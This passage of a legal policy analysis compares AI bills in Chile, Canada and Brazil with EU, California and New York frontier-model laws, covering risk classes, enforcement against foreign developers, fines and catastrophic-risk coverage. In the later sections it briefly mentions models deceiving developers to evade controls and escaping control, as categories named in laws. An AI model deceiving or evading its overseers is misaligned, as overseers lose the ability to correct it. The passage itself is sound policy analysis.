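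A developer's own chatbot would probably have been a limited-risk system, for which the main requirement was to tell people they were dealing with a machine. The bill defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a developer could to some extent keep its assistant out of the high-risk class by not presenting it as suitable for high-risk uses. Canada's 2023 amendments had a similar weakness.

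The science ministry could perhaps have closed this gap by regulation. Article 7 defined high-risk systems as those that might cause significant harm to health, safety, rights, the environment or consumers, and left the ministry to list them. The definition did not exclude a very capable general-purpose assistant. An advisory council with members from the state, universities, industry and civil society would have proposed the list, but Amunátegui and colleagues note that the Chamber removed the council from the bill.

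### When "use" means development

The Chamber's version covers developers, even though article 1 states that the law's purpose is to "regulate the uses" of AI systems. The last paragraph of article 6 defines "use" as "the development, testing and validation of AI systems", along with their distribution, release and "any activity carried out by an operator".

Because the definition counts building a system as using it, the law can bind a developer even if only others use the finished system. The definition also extends the period the law can cover, and a regulator might argue that this includes a model's training.

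Not every developer may have safety duties, because the requirements still depend on the risk class. Article 6 reserves the high-risk class for uses that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights, "especially if these systems fail" or people use them improperly. A regulator could argue that training a model capable of helping someone attack a hospital's network fits this description, because the danger comes from improper use. The developer could reply that a model with no fixed purpose poses no identifiable risk to anyone's rights, so its development belongs in the residual class of uses "without evident risk".

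The developer probably has the stronger argument, because the classes make little sense unless a system's purpose is already known. The change from the 2024 wording also helps the developer slightly, because the earlier high-risk class mentioned health, safety and the environment separately from fundamental rights. However, Chile's constitution protects life, physical integrity and a clean environment as rights, so the practical difference may be small.

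Amunátegui and colleagues consider this a basic design fault. They argue that legislators can't classify risk by function when one model serves many functions, and that the bill "ignores the technical reality" of foundation models. A chatbot raises questions of consumer law when it answers customers and of medical liability when it assists in surgery. They are also surprised that the bill has no safeguard against tampering with training data, which could corrupt every product built on a model.

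### A proposal for training standards

Amunátegui and colleagues want Chile to abandon both the general law and its risk classes. Specialised regulators would deal with particular uses under existing sectoral laws. They also propose minimum standards for building and training AI that would apply regardless of what a system is for or who uses it.

The second part of this proposal would create a more explicit model-level duty than either version of the bill contains. Developers would have to provide information, maintain reasonable traceability, and run tests and controls in proportion to the harm they could foresee. The required level of care would differ between the developer, the supplier, the firm that integrates the model and the people who use it. The duty would have no compute threshold.

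The proposal is hard to reconcile with the same paper's recommendation to concentrate on applications because models are not dangerous in themselves. If that were right, there would be little reason to regulate training separately. The paper's better argument is that some faults, such as unlawful or biased training data, enter a model during training and then appear in every sector that uses it.

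Enforcement would come mainly from the civil courts, after somebody had suffered harm, and nobody would have the job of stopping a release. Courts would presume that a developer had acted with due care if it had certified compliance with an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the US government's AI risk management framework. This would give companies a reason to adopt good practices without waiting for a regulator. But ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate would not show that anyone had tested a particular model for dangerous abilities. The presumption could therefore protect a developer with good procedures but an unsafe model.

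The paper also proposes that public bodies use only models that have passed an audit, and that they keep the audit reports public. This rule would apply to the public bodies using the models, but it could also affect foreign developers, because a company that wanted government customers would have to allow an audit of its model.

### The Kast government's replacement

The new government rejects the European approach more thoroughly. In August 2026 the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the Boric bill "incongruous" and looked instead to the United States and Singapore, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). By October Lincolao was preparing a text without risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). Experts warned that it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights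 unprotected, according to Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026).

Officials at the presidency and the finance ministry also raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the draft, including to a proposal to let technology firms write off all of an investment at once for tax purposes, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The Senate's science committee waited for the draft, then went ahead without it. In November the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in principle and set 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*.

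The government met the deadline. Its text is a framework law that lets companies develop and use AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the state, and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws, according to Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*.

Leaving penalties to other laws is a bigger change than not requiring prior authorisation. The Boric government's science ministry had maintained that its bill required no authorisation either, only compliance with the rules for high-risk uses. But the existing bill does provide for fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, or about 1.4 million US dollars. Without penalties of its own, the new law would depend on statutes written for other purposes. Chile's data protection law could apply to a developer that trained on personal data unlawfully, and consumer law to a company whose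 chatbot misled customers. Neither obviously applies to a developer that released a model without testing whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

The replacement also leaves open whether developers may train on protected works. The 2024 bill would have changed Chile's copyright law to let developers extract and statistically analyse such works, provided this was not a disguised way of exploiting them. Brazil's Senate chose nearly the opposite rule. Olmos and Rivera report that copyright and the tax incentives are left for Congress to debate.

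If the Senate adopts the government's text, it goes back to the Chamber, which has already passed a bill with risk classes and fines. If the deputies reject the changes, a joint committee of both houses has to negotiate a compromise.

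## Whether the bills can bind foreign developers

AIDA, Bill C-34 and Brazil's AI bill could all apply to a company with no office or staff in the country. But to enforce them, the regulator needs information about a model that the company may have trained in California, and there must be a way to make the company pay or stop if it breaks the law. Canada's texts provide for very large fines, but neither Canada nor Brazil has an easy way to collect from a company that keeps no money in the country.

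### Which foreign companies the bills cover

Under section 5.1 of Canada's 2023 amendments, AIDA's main duties depended on whether a company made a system or model available in the course of international or interprovincial trade. The section did not mention where the company was based or where it had trained the model. An American company that sold chatbot subscriptions in Toronto or model access to Canadian software firms would have been engaged in international trade. Read alone, the wording would also cover a sale from California to Peru. But Canadian courts look for a real and substantial connection to Canada before they apply a regulatory law to someone abroad, and paying customers in Canada would generally provide one.

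Section 38 of AIDA, in the text that Austin and colleagues compiled, explicitly covered some foreign conduct. It would have made it a crime to develop an AI system using personal information while knowing or believing that the information came from an offence. That included an act committed "anywhere" that would have been an offence in Canada. A developer that trained a model on stolen medical records could not have argued in its defence that the theft took place in another country. Prosecutors would still have had to justify trying a company in Canada if it did the training in Oregon.

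Bill C-34 covers chatbots that the public in Canada can access, whether or not the company advertises there or charges Canadians. A small French companion app made without Canada in mind could therefore be a chatbot service under the bill, though probably not a regulated one.

The position in Brazil is less clear. According to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*, a law-firm comparison with EU law, the Senate's text applies to anyone whose systems produce effects in Brazil, wherever they are established. But the bill's opening articles refer only to AI "in Brazil", as the first article of the 2023 bill did in AGORA's English copy. The difference hardly matters for a foreign company whose chatbot has Brazilian subscribers, because it is offering its system on the Brazilian market. It could matter a great deal for a developer that sells only to a customer in Portugal, which then sells a finished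 product in Brazil. Chile's 2024 bill avoided this doubt by covering foreign providers whenever people used their systems' output in Chile.

Canadian courts have been willing to apply local law to foreign AI companies. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial-recognition service, which some Canadian police forces tried. In February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview had broken Canadian privacy law. Clearview replied that the law did not apply to it, but in December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner ordered it to stop collecting images of people in the province. The province's Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2024, nearly four years after the findings. The commissioner could not itself fine the company.

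In November 2025 the Ontario Superior Court ruled that Canadian news publishers could sue OpenAI in Ontario over the use of their articles in training. OpenAI had argued that the case belonged in the United States. The court decided only that it could hear the case, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had infringed copyright or whether Canadian law governs training that takes place outside Canada. But the ruling makes it harder for a foreign developer with many Canadian users to argue that Canadian courts lack jurisdiction over it.

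### When a developer's duties pass to a Canadian company

The drafters of the 2023 amendments anticipated that a foreign developer might ignore AIDA. In that case, the next company in the chain would have had to make sure that somebody did the work. Suppose a firm in Winnipeg builds hiring software on a model from a developer in San Francisco:

1. The developer supplies the model for use in hiring software. Section 9 requires it to have measures for the training data and for the risk of bias, and to prepare a model card.
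2. The developer does none of this. Before the Winnipeg firm first releases its software, section 10(1)(f) requires the firm to ensure that the measures and the model card exist.
3. The firm releases the software without them. An employer runs it and has reasonable grounds to believe that something is missing. Section 11(1)(a) then requires the employer to ensure that all the conditions of release are met, including those concerning the model.

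Section 8.2(1)(a) contained a similar rule for general-purpose systems. If a foreign developer had released an all-purpose assistant without testing its safeguards or obtaining the third-party assessment, a Canadian company that managed the assistant's operations would have had to ensure that both were done, but again only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that they had not been.

This would have given the Commissioner someone within Canadian jurisdiction to hold responsible, and Canadian firms a reason to ask for documents before signing a contract. If enough firms had insisted, a large developer might well have prepared one model card for all of them.

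The Winnipeg firm would have been responsible for work it could not do. It could have tested the model for bias, but it could not have controlled how the training data had already been collected, or written an accurate model card about data it had never seen. AIDA would have given the firm no right to demand this information. The Commissioner could have ordered the developer to explain whether it meant the model for high-impact systems, but would have had to protect any confidential business information in the reply. If the developer refused to help, the firm's only safe choices would have been to find another model or not to release the software.

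A firm that released it anyway risked a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For a firm with annual revenue of C$4 million, the maximum would have been C$10 million, or two and a half years' revenue. The firm could have defended itself by proving due diligence, for example with its letters to the developer and its own test results. But that defence would have been weak if the firm knew there was no model card and went ahead anyway.

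An employer's duty under section 11(1)(a), by contrast, depended on having reasonable grounds to believe that something was missing. An employer that never asked its supplier for anything might not have had such grounds, and so might have avoided the duty. The Winnipeg firm could not have avoided section 10(1)(f) this way, because that section applied regardless of what the firm knew.

The arrangement also did not address a foreign developer that ran its own chatbot for the Canadian public. The developer would have been both the first supplier and the operator, so no Canadian company could take on the duty.

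Brazil's bill relies more on existing liability law. Under the country's consumer code, companies that contribute to the same harm are jointly liable, and consumers can generally sue where they live. If a bank in Curitiba uses a foreign developer's model to refuse a street vendor a loan, and the code covers the vendor, the vendor can sue the bank, which can then try to recover its losses from the developer. The bank can pursue a foreign company much more easily than the vendor can, though its contract with the developer may require arbitration abroad.

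It is unclear what the vendor or the bank would have to prove. Barbieri Advogados considers the Senate's text ambiguous on whether companies with high-risk systems are liable only if they were at fault, and expects the Chamber to settle the point.

### Getting information from abroad

Under Bill C-34, a summons from the Digital Safety Commission would have the same force as one from a superior court, but it would be largely unenforceable outside Canada. The Commission has to hold its hearings in Canada, and an engineer in San Francisco could ignore its summons unless an American court agreed to help. A warrant for a remote search probably would not cover a server in Oregon, and even if it did, the inspectors would probably need the company's password.

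The Commission's more useful powers discourage companies from ignoring it. A company that receives a notice of violation and does not respond in time is deemed to have committed the violation, so a foreign operator could not prevent a finding by refusing to take part. The Commission could also require operators to disclose their revenue, which it needs to calculate a penalty.

The power to demand documents from a model supplier would help inspectors only if they knew what to ask for. The American developer behind the Halifax companion app does not have to file a safety plan for the app, so an inspector might not know which tests it had run.

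Regulators in other countries may already hold the relevant documents. The EU's AI Office, for instance, supervises developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's mandate under Bill C-34 includes working with international counterparts, although European confidentiality rules might limit what it could obtain. AIDA named only Canadian bodies as partners for sharing information, such as the Privacy Commissioner and the competition and financial regulators, but allowed regulations to add others.

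Canada's investigation of OpenAI suggests that an investigation without a deadline can be very slow. The federal privacy commissioner began investigating ChatGPT in April 2023, and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the following month. Two years later they had published no findings, and OpenAI had released several new models. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, a companion bill, C-36, would move oversight of private-sector privacy to the Digital Safety Commission. One regulator could then examine a chatbot's safety and its use of personal data together, but it would also have much more work.

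Brazil's ANPD got a faster result from Meta. On 2 July 2024, within a week of a new privacy policy taking effect, the authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. Meta switched off some of its AI features in Brazil and then proposed a compliance plan. At the end of August the ANPD lifted the ban on negotiated conditions, which included notifying users, making it easier for them to object and leaving out the data of minors.

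The ANPD succeeded largely because it stopped something that Meta wanted to do immediately. A regulator that asks for test records after a developer has trained and released a model has much less leverage. Article 30 of Brazil's AI bill mostly concerns such records.

Barbieri Advogados write that the ANPD might not meaningfully enforce an AI law approved in 2026 until 2030 or later. They base this on the timetable for Brazil's data protection law, which passed in 2018. The ANPD began work in 2020 and issued its first significant sanction in 2023. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because the ANPD already exists. However, enforcing the AI law would take more technical skill. The ANPD could object to Meta's plan after reading a privacy policy, but it would need technical staff to judge whether a model poses systemic risk, and Barbieri Advogados describe its technical staff as limited.

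### The largest possible fines

The table shows the highest fine for a single breach by a hypothetical frontier developer. Its worldwide revenue is C$60 billion, including C$1.5 billion from Canada and C$1 billion, or about 4 billion reais, from Brazil. The calculations assume that one company earns all the revenue and use an approximate exchange rate of four reais to the Canadian dollar.

| Law and breach | Formula | Revenue that counts | Maximum |
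|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA: breach of the main duties | Greater of C$10 million and 3% | The company's, worldwide | C$1.8 billion |
| AIDA: general criminal offences | Greater of C$25 million and 5% | The company's, worldwide | C$3 billion |
| Bill C-34: ordinary violation | Greater of C$10 million and 3% | The whole group's, worldwide | C$1.8 billion |
| Bill C-34: operator's offence, such as defying an order | Greater of C$20 million and 5% | The whole group's, worldwide | C$3 billion |
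| Bill C-34: model supplier refuses an inspector's demand | Greater of C$5 million and 1.5% | The whole group's, worldwide | C$900 million |
| Brazil's AI bill | Up to 2%, and no more than R$50 million | The group's, in Brazil, without taxes | R$50 million (C$12.5 million) |

Under Bill C-34, a chatbot operator with inadequate safeguards faces the 3% penalty. The fine of C$20 million or 5% often cited in accounts of the bill is for offences such as disobeying the Commission's orders, obstructing it or misleading it.

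In Brazil, R$50 million is almost certainly a ceiling on fines, whereas the fixed amounts in the Canadian texts raise the maximum for small companies. BMA, a Brazilian law firm, said the original 2023 bill limited fines to R$50 million per infraction and, for private companies, to 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) says the text before the Chamber allows fines of up to R$50 million, and a Senate amendment to the sanctions article, published by the Senado Federal, refers to a total limit. Barbieri Advogados' shorter summary, R$50 million "or" 2%, could suggest a choice between the two. In the example, 2% of Brazilian revenue would be R$80 million, so the ceiling lowers the maximum fine by R$30 million. It makes no difference to companies with less than R$2.5 billion in Brazilian revenue.

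The newspaper calls such a fine proportionate for a multinational but "a death sentence" for a Brazilian start-up, because a typical early investment round for an AI company raised R$10 million to R$50 million in 2024. Both descriptions look wrong if the 2% limit applies as BMA describes it. A start-up with R$10 million in sales would pay at most R$200,000 per infraction, and the developer in the example earns C$12.5 million in less than two hours.

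Daily fines would not necessarily add much. Under the same amendment, which Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed, coercive fines imposed before or during a case would have counted towards the total limit. At R$50,000 a day, the rate in the Meta order, a company could have disobeyed for 1,000 days before its fines reached that limit.

AIDA's fines required a criminal conviction, and the table shows the maximums for the more serious form of prosecution. AIDA also let Cabinet create a separate system of administrative penalties, with the amounts set by regulation. Under Bill C-34, the Commission can impose the 3% penalty itself if it finds that a violation more likely than not occurred.

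AIDA also had no rule for corporate groups. If the offender had been a Canadian subsidiary with revenue of C$1.5 billion, 3% of its revenue would have been C$45 million, a fortieth of the figure for the whole developer. Bill C-34 prevents this by counting the whole group's revenue as the operator's if one company wholly owns the other or they publish consolidated accounts.

Under Bill C-34, each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, so ten days could in theory cost the developer C$18 billion. A penalty that large is unlikely, because the Commission must consider how it would affect the company's ability to stay in business. But the rule means an operator could not treat a 3% penalty as a one-off fee for ignoring the law.

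### Collecting the money

An unpaid penalty under Bill C-34 becomes a debt to the Crown, and the government has three years to begin recovering it. The Commission can register the debt in the Federal Court, which gives it the effect of a judgment. The government could then try to collect from the company's bank accounts, property and money owed by Canadian customers. Google has all of these in Canada, but a developer that sells subscriptions online and receives the payments in California may have very little there.

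American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines. Bill C-34 counts the whole group's revenue when setting a fine, but it does not make every company in the group liable for the debt. The government could therefore have a claim for C$1.8 billion against a parent company in Delaware but none against its subsidiary in Toronto.

EU law requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. AIDA had no such requirement, and Bill C-34's table of provisions lists none. The bill leaves cabinet to decide how the Commission serves documents on a company. A representative would give the Commission someone to notify, even if the representative had no money to seize.

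A country can block the service of a foreign company that has no local representative, as Brazil did in 2024. The social network X had closed its Brazilian office during a dispute over court orders to block accounts. On 30 August, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court ordered internet providers to block X nationwide because it had not named a legal representative. The court also froze the accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company controlled, like X, by Elon Musk, and transferred about R$18 million from the two companies towards X's fines. X then appointed a representative, complied with the orders and paid the rest of the fines, which came to R$28.6 million in all. Moraes allowed it to return on 8 October.

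The amount was trivial for Musk's companies, so X probably changed its mind because it was losing millions of users, and perhaps because of the threat to Starlink. But the Supreme Court was acting in its own proceedings, and the ANPD could not simply do the same to an AI developer. Blocking also works better on a website than on a model, because a Brazilian bank that had downloaded the weights could keep running them on its own computers after the developer's site was blocked.

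Canada's Commission would have fewer means of enforcement, because its compliance orders can bind operators but not internet providers or app stores. AIDA's emergency power to stop a dangerous system covered anyone who managed the system's operations, including Canadian businesses running a foreign one. The minister could therefore have ordered those businesses to stop running the system without having to enforce an order against its developer.

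Damages from private lawsuits may be easier to enforce than fines, because American courts are more willing to recognise foreign judgments that award compensation. If the Canadian news publishers won damages from OpenAI in Ontario, they could ask a California court to enforce the award. The same court would probably refuse to enforce a regulator's fine, even if the fine were larger.

### Leaving the market

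A developer can also respond to a law by leaving the market. In the example, the maximum penalty for one ordinary violation in Canada is C$1.8 billion, which is more than the developer earns there in a year. If its managers thought such a penalty was at all likely, they would have good reason to block Canadian users. Brazil's maximum is 1.25% of the developer's Brazilian revenue, so a fine alone would be very unlikely to make it leave.

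Companies have carried out such threats before, though usually by removing one product. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under the Online News Act, while Google kept carrying news and agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta also suspended AI features in Brazil, but only temporarily. X gave in after less than six weeks without access to Brazil. Large companies seem fairly willing to withdraw a product that earns them little in a country, but not their main business.

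A company loses less by staying out of a country than by leaving one where it already has customers. Anthropic did not offer its Claude chatbot in Canada until June 2024 or in Brazil until August 2024, although neither country had an AI law. A new regulation might therefore delay new models without driving out existing ones.

The cost of complying also depends on what the developer already does elsewhere. Barbieri Advogados expects a company that meets EU requirements to have covered most of what Brazil's bill demands, apart from its rules on individual rights and liability. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada brought AIDA's definitions closer to international ones, partly because, it reported, businesses had complained about the cost of dealing with different rules in each jurisdiction. A developer that had already tested and documented a model for Europe would save little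 by leaving the Canadian market.

A company can still be held responsible for past violations after it leaves Canada. Clearview stopped offering its service there in July 2020, during the investigation, but the commissioners still published their findings and the provinces still issued orders. Under Bill C-34, the Commission would have three years after learning of a violation to issue a notice. However, a company that had left would have less reason to pay and probably fewer assets in the country.

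A developer could also leave only part of the Canadian market. Under Bill C-34, it could close its own chatbot to Canadians but keep selling model access to firms like the Halifax start-up. It would keep some of its Canadian revenue, and the start-ups would have the operator's duties. This would not have worked under AIDA's 2023 amendments, which also covered general-purpose systems that developers supplied to other businesses.

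## Whether any of the bills reaches catastrophic risk

A regulator can collect a fine, even a billion-dollar one, only if someone has breached a legal duty. The worst outcomes that researchers and developers discuss include a model giving an amateur expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack by itself, or escaping its developer's control. Duties based on how a system is used would seldom apply to these cases.

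Six questions help to judge whether a law deals with such risks:

1. Does its definition of harm include harm to a very large number of people?
2. Do its duties begin before release, or while the developer is using the model only internally?
3. Must the developer test the model for dangerous capabilities?
4. Must it protect the model's weights from theft?
5. Must it report serious incidents to an authority?
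6. Does a threshold pick out frontier models?

The second question matters because a company's staff usually work with a new model before the public does, and during that time someone could steal the model or the company could lose control of it. The fourth matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

### Three laws written for frontier models

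The European Union's AI Act does well on five of the six questions, the exception being internal use. It defines systemic risk by the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and by their effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A developer whose model poses such a risk must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The main risks to examine under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 are cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

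These duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that the developer only uses internally. However, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, and it can learn this before release.

The duties have applied since August 2025. When the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems, it noted that the obligations for general-purpose models already applied. The delay became law in July 2026, so for now the EU has model-level duties in force but has postponed many of its use-based ones.

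California's SB 53 is narrower and more exact. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than US$1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

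- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. It also excludes harm that builds up slowly. For example, a model that made telephone fraud slightly more effective for thousands of criminals might cost people billions of dollars without causing any incident of the required size.

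Under California's law, any company that trains a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A company with annual revenue above US$500 million must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from its internal use of models. The company normally sends the state a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

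SB 53 lets the companies it covers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and no authority approves them. Each company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum, so a company could perhaps use them very little.

Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer has no duty under the law to tell the state about a theft that hurts nobody. But it must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours when people's lives or physical safety are in imminent danger.

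Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish their risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

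New York went further than California in one respect, by giving its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A legislature can therefore write duties for frontier models trained elsewhere, although New York will be able to enforce them against a California company much more easily than Canada or Brazil could.

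| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Further condition for the heaviest duties | None; the Commission can also designate models below the threshold | Annual revenue above US$500 million | Annual revenue above US$500 million |
| In effect | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
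| Highest fine | Greater of €15 million and 3% of worldwide revenue | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |

The original New York bill also required more than US$100 million in computing costs for a model to count as frontier, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%. For a company at the US$500 million revenue threshold, a fine of US$1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bill C-34 would allow penalties of 3% or more, but it has no comparable duties for frontier developers.

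### When a capable model falls below the threshold

Anthropic's chief science officer reported on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A pseudonymous forum user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic's remark that many of them used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

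SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so most of these models are apparently not "frontier models" under California law. If Anthropic has trained one larger model, it still has to publish a framework. But it does not have to publish a report on each smaller model or tell the state about incidents involving them, even if one is nearly as capable as the largest. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and probably covers most of these models.

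The gap will widen if training methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, just above the EU's threshold, and about 3.7 × 10^24 in three, below it.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would relieve companies whose models are no longer exceptional, but it would also exclude more models like Anthropic's, which reached the frontier with less computation.

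*Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* recommends using training compute only as a first filter. Exceeding the threshold would trigger a notification and closer evaluation, and regulators would update the threshold and combine it with other measures. The EU and California have adopted parts of this approach. The European Commission can designate models that fall below its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model.

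Companies are also discussing measures that could supplement computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A developer would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan wants to collaborate on such measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns during reinforcement learning, when developers teach it to write code and solve scientific problems.

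A Canadian or Brazilian bill that copied California's threshold today would leave out some of the models that matter most. The EU's lower threshold, combined with a power to designate other models, looks like a better starting point.

### The test applied to Canada and Brazil

| Question | Canada's 2023 amendments | Brazil's Senate-passed bill | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | Only as harm to many individuals | Arguably, as an effect on fundamental rights | Only if it fits a listed type of content or behaviour |
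| Duties before release or during internal use | Before release; internal use arguable | Before release; internal use arguable | Neither |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | None specified; tests of safeguards | None specified; records of tests | None |
| Security of weights | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes, after the regulator sets the terms | No general duty |
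| Threshold for frontier models | None | Systemic risk, without a figure | Only a user count |

As written, none of the three bills would reach catastrophic risk. Canada's 2023 amendments contained broad language that a determined regulator might have used to address it, and such a regulator might still use the broad language in Brazil's bill that way. Chile's 2024 bill goes little further, since the only mass harm it mentions is the disruption of critical infrastructure.

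### How far AIDA's definition of harm could stretch

AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. The 2023 amendments kept this definition. But in Annex B, the guide to the amendments, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote that general-purpose systems pose "societal-scale risks". Its example was the effect of synthetic content on disinformation and democratic institutions.

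A government lawyer could have made a respectable argument that defining harm as harm to an individual was enough to cover catastrophic risk. An epidemic harms individuals, and the definition set no limit on how many. People will foreseeably ask an all-purpose assistant about dangerous pathogens, so section 7 would have required its developer to assess that use, take measures against the risk of death and test whether they worked. Cabinet could have used its open-ended power to prescribe further measures, such as capability tests or security for model weights. The minister could also have used an emergency power to stop the system if the danger was imminent.

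The argument is weaker when the victim is not an individual. If someone used a model to disable a hospital's computers, AIDA would have covered injuries to patients but not damage to the hospital's property. Even disinformation, the government's example, may be only partly covered. Section 7 would have required the developer to assess "adverse impacts", which could include damage to an election. But it would have required measures only against "harm or biased output", which does not clearly include such damage. The developer might have recorded the problem and had no duty to reduce it, apart from making the output detectable.

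The required tests would also not have measured how much help a model could give with a pathogen if somebody removed its safeguards or stole its weights. Testing a safeguard shows a developer only whether its assistant refuses to help. Without knowing how much help the model could give, the developer would find it hard to decide how strong the safeguards need to be.

Cabinet could have added new classes to the list of high-impact uses, and would have had to consider risks to the economy and to "any other aspect of Canadian society" when doing so. This power might still have missed some catastrophic risks, because the classes depended on a system's intended uses, and no commercial developer intends its assistant to design a virus. A new class for software used in biological research, for example, might have covered specialised tools but not a general-purpose assistant.

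Much would therefore have depended on regulations that nobody wrote. Annex B does not discuss weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control, so there is little reason to think the first regulations would have required tests for them. A later government could have added such tests without returning to Parliament, which is an advantage over a law with no general-purpose section.

### Brazil's principle and its ban on autonomous weapons

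Brazil's bill lists the prevention of systemic risks among its principles. According to AGORA's English copy, the principle in the 2023 version covered prevention, precaution and mitigation, and extended to risks from "intentional or unintentional uses" and "unforeseen effects" of AI systems. An attack with a biological weapon would be an intentional use, and a model getting out of its developer's control would be an unforeseen effect.

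The bill's definition of systemic risk refers to effects on fundamental rights, which could cover catastrophes. Brazil's constitution protects the right to life, and an event that killed thousands of people would have a significant impact on that right. The ANPD could reasonably decide that a model able to help cause such an event posed systemic risk. The developer would then have to document its tests and the risks it could not mitigate.

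The developer could accept all of this and still do little, because a principle does not specify which tests to run. It could test whether its model produces insults or false medical claims, document the results and never examine whether the model can help make a weapon. The ANPD might reply that the principle requires precaution, and that a developer can reasonably foresee a danger that its competitors already test for. A court might agree, but judges are usually reluctant to punish a company for breaking a rule that it could not have found in the statute.

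The ban on autonomous weapons was added later. The 2023 bill's list of prohibited systems covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by public authorities. The ban affects general-purpose models because developers must take measures against prohibited uses. A developer would have to try to stop customers from using its model to control an armed drone that chooses its own targets.

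The ban covers only autonomous weapons, so it would not apply to a pathogen or a conventional bomb, even if a language model helped someone make it. A cyberattack that chooses its own targets is closer to an autonomous weapon, but whether software counts as a weapon is debatable. The bill also excludes systems used only for national defence, so the ban would not stop the armed forces, the most likely users of autonomous weapons, from developing their own.

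Congress could close much of this gap by adding assistance with weapons capable of mass casualties to the list of prohibited uses. The existing duty to curb such uses would then apply to every developer, whether or not its models pose systemic risk.

### What Bill C-34 would catch

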